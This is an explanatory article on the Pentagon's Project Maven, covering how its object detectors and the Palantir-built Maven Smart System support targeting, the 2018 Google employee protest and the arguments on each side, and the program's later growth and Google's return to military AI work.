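# Project Maven: the Pentagon's AI targeting program and the Google employees' revolt against it

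## What Project Maven is and how its targeting software works

Project Maven is a US military program that applies machine learning to intelligence and targeting. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) began it on 26 April 2017 to find objects in drone video. Outside the military, it is best known for a 2018 revolt at Google, where employees protested against the company's contract to work on it. The program later produced the Maven Smart System, software from the data-analysis company Palantir that puts many sources of intelligence on one map and handles targeting from first detection to the order to fire. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a given region or domain, now use the system, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

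The program, its detection algorithms and the Maven Smart System are easy to confuse. An algorithm that draws a box around a truck does much less than software that sends the truck's coordinates to a missile battery, and much of the argument about Maven depends on which one people mean.

### More video than anyone could watch

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created the program with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017). The team was to turn the "enormous volume of data available to DoD" into usable intelligence. Its first job was to work on full-motion video, the continuous footage that drones and other aircraft send back, from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS).

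Allen (2017) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day. A team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it, and nobody ever looked at most of the rest. The work was dull, since analysts counted cars and people on a screen and typed the counts into PowerPoint or Excel. They also missed things in the footage they did watch. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, give the example of five people who stared at one screen all day and still missed a lot. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force lieutenant general who directed the new team, told a conference that adding 1,000 analysts was "neither realistic nor feasible" on the budget at the time (*Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*, Trajectory Magazine, 2017).

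Work's memo gave the team three tasks. First, the team had to organize the labeling of data and develop, buy or modify algorithms. Second, it had to find the necessary computing power and a way to get it into the field. Third, it had to build the results into existing programs of record (programs with their own continuing line in the defense budget) in 90-day sprints, a way of working taken from Silicon Valley.

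The founding team had six members, none of them an expert in AI. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it day to day. He had arrived at the Pentagon in 2016 and joined Deputy Secretary Work's strategy group, where he argued that Work should concentrate on AI. Probasco (2024) traces the memo to that argument in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

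Accounts differ on what the founders wanted. According to Allen, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow, data-heavy problem "where human lives weren't at stake" and where an occasional failure would do little harm. Counting cars in video fit that description. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spoke with Cukor every Friday for a year, writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026) that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. Both accounts can be true, since it is sensible to start an ambitious plan with a modest task. Under the memo, the project would move on to other areas of defense intelligence once the first sprints had worked, though the memo did not mention targeting.

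### How a detector learns, and how it fails

Maven's first algorithms used computer vision, machine learning that detects and classifies objects in images or video. To build such a detector, people first go through still images, mark each object of interest and give it a name from a fixed list, such as "vehicle" or "building". Allen reported that Maven's labelers had done more than 150,000 images by December 2017 and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. In a 2024 magazine article, Manson put the total at 4 million or more.

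The model that learns from these images is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs each image through the network, compares the output with the labels people gave, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next output closer to the labels. It goes through the whole set of images many times. The Pentagon's ordinary computers were practically useless for this, so the team built clusters of graphics processors from scratch.

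After training, the network can process unlabeled footage. For each frame it returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the software displays the boxes that score above some threshold. The label gives only the class, such as "vehicle," so the analyst cannot tell from it whose vehicle it is or whether anyone may lawfully attack it.

A detector can err by boxing something that is not there (a false alarm) or by failing to box something that is (a miss). Suppose a video contains 100 trucks and the detector draws 90 boxes, 72 of them around trucks. It has raised 18 false alarms and missed 28 trucks. Its precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 72/90, or 80 percent. Its recall, the share of trucks it found, is 72/100, or 72 percent. Raising the threshold generally removes false alarms but causes more misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so someone has to decide how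 many of each to accept.

The first algorithms were deployed to the Middle East in early December 2017, a little over six months after the project started. They identified people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 percent after a week, which could mean precision, recall or another measure. The team also connected the algorithm to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates an object's coordinates and shows them on a map. This technically small step made it possible to locate the objects the algorithm identified.

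Analysts with US forces in Somalia, another early user, found the algorithms distracting and soon stopped using them, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software assessed every frame of video separately, so the boxes flickered as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. (At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a truck in four frames out of five will miss it in six frames every second.) It also picked up everything. Maven then sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit among them and adjust the tool, including whether it marked a person with an open box or with a solid blob that might hide a weapon on the shoulder. Opinion began to improve when the algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. One detection is little evidence of the software's error rate, and Manson said the technology remained unreliable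 for years afterward.

A detector is also limited by its training images. It learns whatever pixel patterns accompany the label "tank", so if every tank it saw stood on sand in bright light, it partly learns to recognize the sand and the light. Allen noted that the training set therefore has to cover many altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. When American staff began using Maven to observe the Russian army in Ukraine in February 2022, its models were not adapted to snow or to tanks, and engineers retrained them overnight on fresh satellite images. A change in weather alone can reduce accuracy. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm's performance had slipped as conditions changed, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, a sound precaution that depends on somebody noticing the drop.

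### From a box on the screen to an order to fire

Before a unit can fire at an object boxed on a video feed, it needs coordinates, a judgment that the object is a lawful target, a weapon within range and someone's permission. Cukor wanted all of this on one digital map, where an operator could click on a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. He hoped Google would provide this map, which Manson calls a "Google Earth for war", and took the idea to Palantir when Google did not renew its contract.

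The Maven Smart System draws on more than 179 data feeds, by the count Manson gave GZERO Media (2026), including drone video, commercial and military satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and some public sources. The software correlates them, so that an image, a radar return and a signal from the same spot appear together on a map that also shows friendly forces. Detection algorithms scan the imagery and draw boxes around objects such as a rocket launcher parked beside a road. In the version Manson described in 2024, a yellow outline meant a possible target, and a blue one meant friendly forces or a no-strike zone.

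A person then has to check the AI's labels. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this validation among the system's functions. In a Kentucky National Guard account of an artillery brigade that used the system, the AI filters the data by criteria that users have set, an intelligence analyst receives the remaining data, and operations staff check it against the commander's objective.

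If they accept the launcher, it joins a list of targets that operators rank by priority; otherwise it goes no further. The software helps with the ranking and suggests a weapon based on what is nearby, what suits the target, how long it would take to arrive and how the available aircraft are loaded. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated a tool in 2026 that recommends which bombers and munitions to assign to which targets. The request then moves up the chain of command inside the same software.

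Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain in *Beyond Targeting* that once a person approves a strike, the system automatically sends the target data and fire order to an artillery unit. It sends them through the Army's existing fire-control system, so soldiers don't have to retype coordinates, which is slow and error-prone. Orders can take longer to reach aircraft. In a 2023 exercise, an Air Force controller received the target from the Army's software and passed it on to the planes, according to the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality*. After the strike, analysts examine the damage and can store their assessment in the system.

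The software gathers, detects, plots, helps to sort, suggests and transmits. People confirm that the object is correctly labelled, judge whether they may strike it, choose among the suggestions and give the order. Manson found that this division of work was changing when she spent time with the system's developers in 2023 and 2024. She told Hendrix that the developers' diagram of the decision cycle showed people at six points. Computers were taking over at three of the six, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor.

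The approval step exists because the Army's procedures call for it, not because of a technical obstacle. Probasco describes a system that follows the Army's accepted doctrine and workflow. Work told Manson that for him AI had always been about the pursuit of autonomy, including what he called autonomy at rest, a system that identifies targets, pairs them with weapons, and could eventually run by itself.

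The system has included large language models, the technology behind chatbots, since late 2024. Manson explained to Bateman that these models speed up the work around the decision, rather than finding the launcher in the image. They can summarize reports, answer questions about documents a user uploads, search a large store of text and draft recommendations. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Pentagon users were going through 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day during the air war against Iran. That is roughly 15 billion words.

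An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, told Manson that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised that to 1,000, and language models to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. These figures describe capacity rather than actual strikes, and they come from an agency with a large part in running Maven. They also leave out the time needed for checking. An analyst can compare a doubtful box with the picture underneath it in a moment, but checking a doubtful sentence in a summary means going back to the reports, which uses up the time the summary saved. Manson warned in the GZERO interview that the pace is quietly eroding the chance to verify.

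### Scarlet Dragon: 743 minutes, then less than one

The XVIII Airborne Corps, the Army's rapid-deployment headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, did more than any other unit to make the Maven Smart System usable. Its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". The exercises that followed, called Scarlet Dragon, began as a tabletop game in the headquarters basement, according to the Department of War. They progressed from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles that matched the exercise calendar, and company engineers sat beside the soldiers, teaching them the software and noting what annoyed them. Early on, one soldier said in cruder terms that the software did not work, according to Probasco's study.

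A first trial in August 2020 did not go especially well. The first live shot came that December, according to C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021). An algorithm searched commercial satellite images and found an inflatable tank standing in the open on the base. A person approved the target, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile launcher, which hit the tank. This was the Army's first AI-assisted artillery strike. In an August 2024 speech covered by Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said the "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes, or more than twelve hours, and now took under one minute.

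The 743-minute figure may exaggerate the improvement. In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI targeting, said the software had cut decision-making from as long as five hours to one hour, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. If he and Cogbill were timing the same steps, the first AI-assisted strike took more than twice as long as the older method. In that case 743 minutes reflects how badly the first attempt went, and five hours is the fairer baseline. Cutting five hours to under a minute would still be an enormous gain.

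It would be a gain only in speed. In remarks recorded by MeriTalk (2024), Cogbill described the purpose of the early exercises as "shortening a kill chain", the military's term for the steps from identifying a possible target to firing on it. No families live on a practice range, and the organizers know where the targets are. The tank at Fort Bragg was inflatable, according to Army Times, though some accounts call it a decommissioned tank. Armies use inflatable tanks to fool enemy sensors. The box around the tank counted as a success in the exercise, but in a war it would have been a false alarm and a wasted missile.

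The best-known claim about the system's efficiency comes from Probasco's study, for which her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 operation drew on more than 2,000 staff. However, the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the 20 do not include the engineers who worked beside the soldiers. Two decades of better networks would probably have reduced the 2003 headcount somewhat without any AI. Probasco calls the system perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one. Even with generous allowances for all this, the software seems to account for a good deal of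 the hundredfold difference.

Army leaders hope to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. A cell of 20 people working in parallel would have 72 seconds for each decision. By his own estimate, one senior targeting officer is already faster. He said for Manson's 2024 article that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, and 30 without it, or one every two minutes. His estimate does not show how he used the 75 seconds that Maven saves him on each target. He may have spent them finding coordinates in another program, in which case nothing is lost, but he may also have spent some of them examining the target.

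## The 2018 dispute at Google: the case for refusing the work and the case for doing it

Google won its share of the Project Maven work in September 2017 and kept quiet about it for more than five months. Its contract was with ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, rather than the Pentagon, and neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Google's managers discussed going public. In emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black of the defense sales team warned that the news would get out eventually and asked whether it would be best to release it "on our terms". Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, called the subject "red meat to the media" and worried about the company's image.

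Many employees first heard of the contract in late February 2018, when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron broke the story on 6 March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published on the technology site Gizmodo. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning toolkit, for use on unclassified data. The spokesperson added that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

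The employees' protest letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, became public on 4 April with about 3,100 signatures. The letter, printed in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, ends by demanding that Google cancel the project immediately and write, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Nearly 4,000 employees had signed by mid-May, when Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen were resigning. By early June, more than 4,600 had signed and at least 13 had resigned, according to Firstpost. The Bloomberg reporter Mark Bergen put the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 85,000, so about one in eighteen had signed. That is a lot for a company petition, though it doesn't show what the others thought. Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Maven, said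 in FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary* that some engineers on the project felt ostracized by their colleagues.

Academics joined the protest in May with the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, helped write it. More than 90 people had signed when it came out, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and 1,179 had signed by 25 June, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the kind of neural network Maven used. The letter went further than the employees' own by also asking Google to keep users' personal data out of military operations and to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

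On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, The Intercept (2018) reported. According to attendees' accounts relayed in Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she said that the backlash had been bad for the company and that Google had pursued the contract when it was actively seeking military work. She did not concede in either remark that the work was wrong. A week later, in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) rejected the demand for immediate cancellation, writing that "Google Cloud honors its contracts".

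Google therefore worked on Maven for another nine months. As the contract was ending, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over. That company would run some of the work on Google's basic cloud computing service, without Google's AI tools.

Accounts of the contract's value differ. Greene told staff that it was for "only" $9 million. In her email, Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25 million to $30 million. A Google Cloud spokesperson declined to discuss the emails. Black also wrote that as the program grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue. It could also mean the Pentagon's spending on the whole program, which cost about $70 million in 2017, according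 to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. Either way, Google hoped for much more than $9 million. Black linked Maven to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently referring to JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. She called the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless".

### Objections to war work and objections to Maven

Google's employees disagreed about which military uses of its technology were objectionable. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015 but saw no problem in the military using Gmail. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* noted that other employees had broader objections. The protest letter opens with the broad view: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Even a perfectly accurate detector and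 promises of human review would not answer that objection.

Walker answered in 2019 that Silicon Valley had always been close to the military and had built on government technologies such as radar, the internet and GPS. This is true, but the signers had not denied it. They argued that Google was a special case because billions of people used its products and its motto was "don't be evil". Asaro asked whether a global company should use its technology "to bolster one country's military dominance", a question that someone in Yemen who keeps her letters and photographs with Google might well ask too.

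Eaves (2018), in *Tech workers revolt*, pointed out that most of Google's engineers, unlike people who went to work for Raytheon or Northrop Grumman, had not signed up to build war machines. This complaint from the employees is a good reason to let an engineer move to another team, but a weaker reason for the whole company to drop a contract that other engineers were willing to work on.

The signers justified that partly by predicting that Maven would "irreparably damage" Google's brand and its ability to recruit. They gave no evidence that the damage would be irreparable, although Li's emails show that management was also worried about the company's image. The academics' fear that Google might combine users' data with military surveillance was more speculative. Greene described a contract for drone video and low-resolution object identification, and did not mention personal data.

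The objections to Maven itself were harder to answer. Greene had assured employees that the software would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The signers replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those same tasks. The academics argued that as commanders came to trust the algorithms, they would be tempted to reduce or drop human review. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones.

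Robert Work, who had created Maven and since left the Pentagon, called the employees' reasoning "a bank shot", a pool term for a shot off the cushion. He said people would review the data before any strike (C4ISRNET, 2018). A 2012 Pentagon policy required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons that use AI. However, the Center for Public Integrity found that the policy did not define the phrase and that it confused Pentagon officials. The Trump administration had discussed telling weapons engineers more clearly that the policy did not forbid autonomy.

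Work was describing how the military used the software in 2018, while the signers were worried about what it would do later. Manson's later reporting on Cukor's and Work's hopes for targeting and autonomy suggests that the signers were largely right about the military's intentions. Google staff were also thinking about more than drawing boxes around objects in video. In emails Gizmodo reviewed, one employee on the project wrote of a "Google-earth-like" surveillance system that would analyze drone footage in near real time.

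Google and the employees also disagreed about how much responsibility a supplier bears. The employees wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." Greene answered that Google could not control everything people did with its technology. Google also said that the software was open source, so the Pentagon could use it with or without Google's help.

This would be a good defense if Google had only published a toolkit, but it was also lending the Pentagon its engineers, as the academics pointed out. According to an internal timeline, Shanahan met 50 members of the Google team in October 2017, and a group from Google Cloud visited Beale Air Force Base a week later to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google's engineers worked with the military throughout to improve it, including its user interface. Because Google was tailoring the product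 to a customer it had met, it knew a good deal about what the product was for and could not disclaim responsibility as easily as a publisher of free code could.

### Lives saved, elected governments and China

Work gave the fullest defense of the project at a conference on 26 June 2018. He said the Pentagon had wanted a first AI task that nobody would mind and had picked "the absolute least objectionable thing", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*. He added that analysts could get through only about 15 percent of the video. To the worry that the data might one day lead to deaths, he replied that it might also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians. He said it could do so by preventing terrorist attacks or errant American strikes, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018).

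If an analyst notices children in a courtyard, a commander can call off the strike, but no one will notice them if the video goes unwatched. Greene gave the example of software that spots landmines in drone footage and alerts the troops. The employees' own principle also supports this argument. If Google is responsible for what others later do with its software, it presumably bears some responsibility for the people who die because it declined to supply any.

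Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports that two speakers at the same conference doubted that anyone could do that calculation. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher, said that counting lives saved obscures a technology's indirect effects. Christina Monaco, an official at the NGA, the imagery agency, asked how many lives one saves by avoiding an action altogether.

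The academics' deeper objection was to "signature strikes", in which the United States attacks people because their behavior, seen from far away, fits a pattern, without knowing what they have done. They also cited the practice of counting all adult men in an area as militants. A better detector finds the men more reliably without changing the rule that makes them targets. Work's argument holds if bad strikes come mainly from poor information, and the academics' if they come mainly from bad rules. Neither side had figures in 2018, and Work's 500 was a number he chose for the sake of argument.

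Shanahan insisted that Maven was "not a weapons project". Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS similarly said in CNAS (2018) that drones spend most of their time watching and that the military values them mainly for this. Both descriptions are fair but incomplete. Breaking Defense (2019), reporting Shanahan's remark, noted that the same analysis could find targets for other forces to strike. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked bidders for technology to help it aim its bombing of ISIS better.

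Another argument for doing the work is that elected governments, not companies, should decide when to use force, because voters can remove a government. If the big technology firms withheld their tools whenever their staff disliked a policy, the firms would have a kind of veto over it. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said that by declining to work on Maven "you're not actually having a discussion" about whether the military will use AI. He argued that it would use AI anyway, and that if less able people built it, their mistakes could put soldiers in danger.

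The academics appealed to democracy too. Google had gone into military work without any public debate, they wrote, and voters can hardly judge a contract they have never heard of. Joshua Marcuse, who directed the Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon's panel of technology advisers, also conceded that while China can conscript its experts, American ones "have to choose to work with us". A government can have the sole right to decide whether to use force without being entitled to any particular company's help. The veto argument would be stronger if only Google could have done the work, but more than a dozen large defense firms offered to take it over.

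That fact also supports the managers' argument to staff that if Google didn't do the job, a less scrupulous rival would. One employee called this argument "terrible" in an interview with Bergen. It is terrible as a general excuse, because there is almost always someone worse. But it still matters to anyone who cares more about how the software turns out than about who built it. The employees answered in their letter that other firms' involvement did not make the work any less risky for Google, which doesn't address the effect on the war.

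Work also complained that Google had opened an AI center in China while its staff objected to helping their own military. He said anything done there would reach the Chinese armed forces, because China's policy is to fuse civilian and military research. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar complaint in November. If they were right, Google had good reason to close the center, but not to work on Maven.

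The argument that China would build such systems whatever Google did is a better one, and the protesters had no real reply to it. Marcuse did not want Americans to arrive at "a smart battlefield with a dumb weapon". The employees' letter does not mention China. The academics called for an international treaty against autonomous weapons, but it would not have covered software like Maven's, which left the decision to a person.

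Work also said the employees had never talked to the Pentagon, but few of them could have known about Google's role before late February 2018. Shanahan blamed secrecy and said the government had been willing to speak but Google was reluctant. The emails mostly support him, since Black wrote that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without Google's approval. Even so, when Conger and Cameron asked about Google's role, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to clarify it. In a memo of 28 June 2018, the Pentagon admitted that it had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative".

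### What the AI Principles ruled out

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. They begin with seven general aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. Then Google lists four kinds of AI application that it will not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, with the proviso that where there is a material risk of harm, Google will go ahead only if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
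- weapons, and anything else whose principal purpose or use is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injuring them;
- surveillance technologies that break "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google said it would continue to work with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. As a compromise, it gave employees a ban on weapons instead of the ban on "warfare technology" they had asked for. The narrower ban leaves out much of what an army needs to fight, including logistics, communications and most intelligence work. The employees had also wanted the rule to bind Google's contractors, but the published text does not mention them.

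The wording left Google a lot of room. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in his headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google itself would judge "overall harm" by weighing harms against benefits. The surveillance clause depends on norms that governments do not agree on. In Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, Asaro listed espionage, mass surveillance and drone surveillance among the disputed areas.

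An unnamed Google official said the company would not have joined Maven if the principles had already existed, because the work came too close to weaponry, according to NDTV's *Google Bars Uses of Its Artificial Intelligence Tech in Weapons*, a Reuters story.

The text can be read either way. Drawing a box around a truck injures nobody, and one could argue that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time. But "directly facilitate" might well cover software that helps people choose what to bomb. The principles also list factors for judging technologies with several uses, including how easily someone could adapt the technology to a harmful use, whether it is unique or generally available, and whether Google is providing a general-purpose tool or a custom solution. TensorFlow alone would do well on the last two. A detector that Google's engineers had adapted for drone analysts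 would do worse, and Cukor's point-and-click targeting map would do worst.

Google's own conduct was not much clearer. Greene wrote that Google would complete the contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles", while a Google official told Reuters that the principles would have kept the company out of it. Google may have narrowed the remaining work or made an exception for a contract it had already signed, but Greene did not explain. In 2019 Walker said that leaving Maven had been a decision about "a discrete contract" and implied nothing broader about working with the Pentagon (Defense One, *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*, 2019). By then, Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the company that was taking over its Maven work on Google's cloud. Google removed the exclusions in February 2025, as Human Rights Watch (2025) reported.

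## After Google left: Palantir, the NGA and whether refusal changed anything

In 2018 Google's managers told staff that if Google refused the Maven work, a less scrupulous rival would do it. If that is true of military AI generally, refusing changes little except which company does the work. People who favor refusal think the customer may lose time finding a replacement, or accept limits on how it uses the product to keep a supplier it needs. They also think other companies may become less willing to do the same work.

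### Palantir's contracts and what the government owns

Palantir took over soon after Google left and has been the main industry partner since, according to CSIS. Other companies also did much of the work. ECS Federal, the contractor that had hired Google, stayed on and led AI integration. Anduril, a defense start-up, joined in 2018 with technology for combining sensor data, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. By early 2026, at least 32 companies were working on Maven, and most of them could have left without stopping it.

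The Maven Smart System remained a prototype for a limited number of operators until May 2024. The Army then awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands and the Joint Staff (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

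A contract ceiling is the most the Pentagon may order, so budgets are a better guide to growth. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the Pentagon planned to spend more than $103 million in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in 2026 on the program that pays for the licenses, and it requested more than $2 billion for 2027. Over $1.5 billion of that request is for wider access to the Maven Smart System. That one-year amount exceeds the contract's ceiling for all orders through 2029. The highest estimate of the value of Google's share of Maven was $15 million.

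NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. It reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with clearance for classified networks, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026).

The system had more than 20,000 US military users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, gave the last two figures at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the growth to the Iran war, but the number of users grew faster in percentage terms in the eight months before January than in the eight months after. Some of these users may rarely use the software. In 2024, CENTCOM, the command for the Middle East, had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only about 2,500 account holders logged in at least a few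 times a week.

The Marine Corps obtained a license on 1 October 2026 that lets every command and organization in the service use Maven. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes the software as owned by the government and developed by Palantir, while Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Each description is partly right, because Palantir kept the rights to its core software and the government got the rights to the logic written specifically for Maven. This split followed a principle used by Drew Cukor, who ran Maven day to day in its early years, that the vendor owns the platform and the customer owns whatever it configures on top.

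The Pentagon owns its configurations but not the Palantir platform they run on. It could take them to another company, but that company would have to make them work on a different platform while units still relied on the old one. The 2027 budget request includes money for other vendors to build applications on the Maven Smart System, which brings in some competition, but those applications will also depend on Palantir's platform. Stanley told Defense One that the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones, and going back gets harder as the military gives up more of them.

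A former senior defense official supported the Pentagon's proposals overall but saw a larger risk in its plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders on one network, known as CJADC2. If Palantir made its software the main platform for that network, the official said, it "would lock them in for a decade" (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026).

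### Two programs of record

The Pentagon has used the label "program of record" for two different parts of Maven. In April 2022 it announced that Project Maven would move from the office of the under secretary for intelligence to the NGA, the imagery agency, but in practice it divided the work. The NGA took the imagery work, including producing computer-vision models. The CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses and managed its text functions, according to CSIS. The under secretary's office also had some duties. The NGA's part of Maven became a program of record in November 2023. Two years later the NGA signed a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years just for labeling data to train its models.

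On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System its own program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a program office in the CDAO would take over the system's administration and oversight from the NGA, and the under secretary for research and engineering would take over authorizing it to operate. All its contracts would move to an existing Army purchasing agreement.

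The 2026 transition to the CDAO covers Palantir's software but apparently not the NGA's detection algorithms, which put many of the boxes on the software's map. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told DefenseScoop that, as she understood the wording, nothing would change for the NGA's Maven, though she intended to check. When asked how the 2026 transition differed from the earlier one, the NGA referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer.

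It is also unclear whether the Pentagon finished on time. By early August it had appointed an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, as program director in the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). But a Pentagon official said that week that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", which suggests the decision may not have been settled. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered. The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed completion since.

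Program-of-record status brings a budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said Palantir's system was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get". Emelia Probasco, whose study covered the Army's exercises, thought the designation wasn't strictly necessary. She saw it mainly as a way to get the armed services to start organizing training and maintenance, and worried that the added structure might stifle the innovation that had made Maven popular. Maven was a pilot project barely a year old when Google was leaving in 2018, but by 2026 a company trying to stop it by withholding its product would have faced an established program with a multiyear budget.

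### Google goes back to military work

Google had begun rebuilding its military business well before it changed its AI Principles. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed from the principles its pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technology that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, justified the change in a blog post he co-wrote by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

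This resembles the argument about China that the Pentagon's supporters made in 2018. It is a fair reason for a company to help its own country's military, but a weaker one for Google to also give up its promise about surveillance, since a company can compete for AI leadership without breaking international norms on spying.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini model. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified tasks such as summarizing meetings and building budgets.

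On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to reject a deal for classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They pointed out that classified networks are not connected to the public internet, so Google could not see what the military did with its models. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day.

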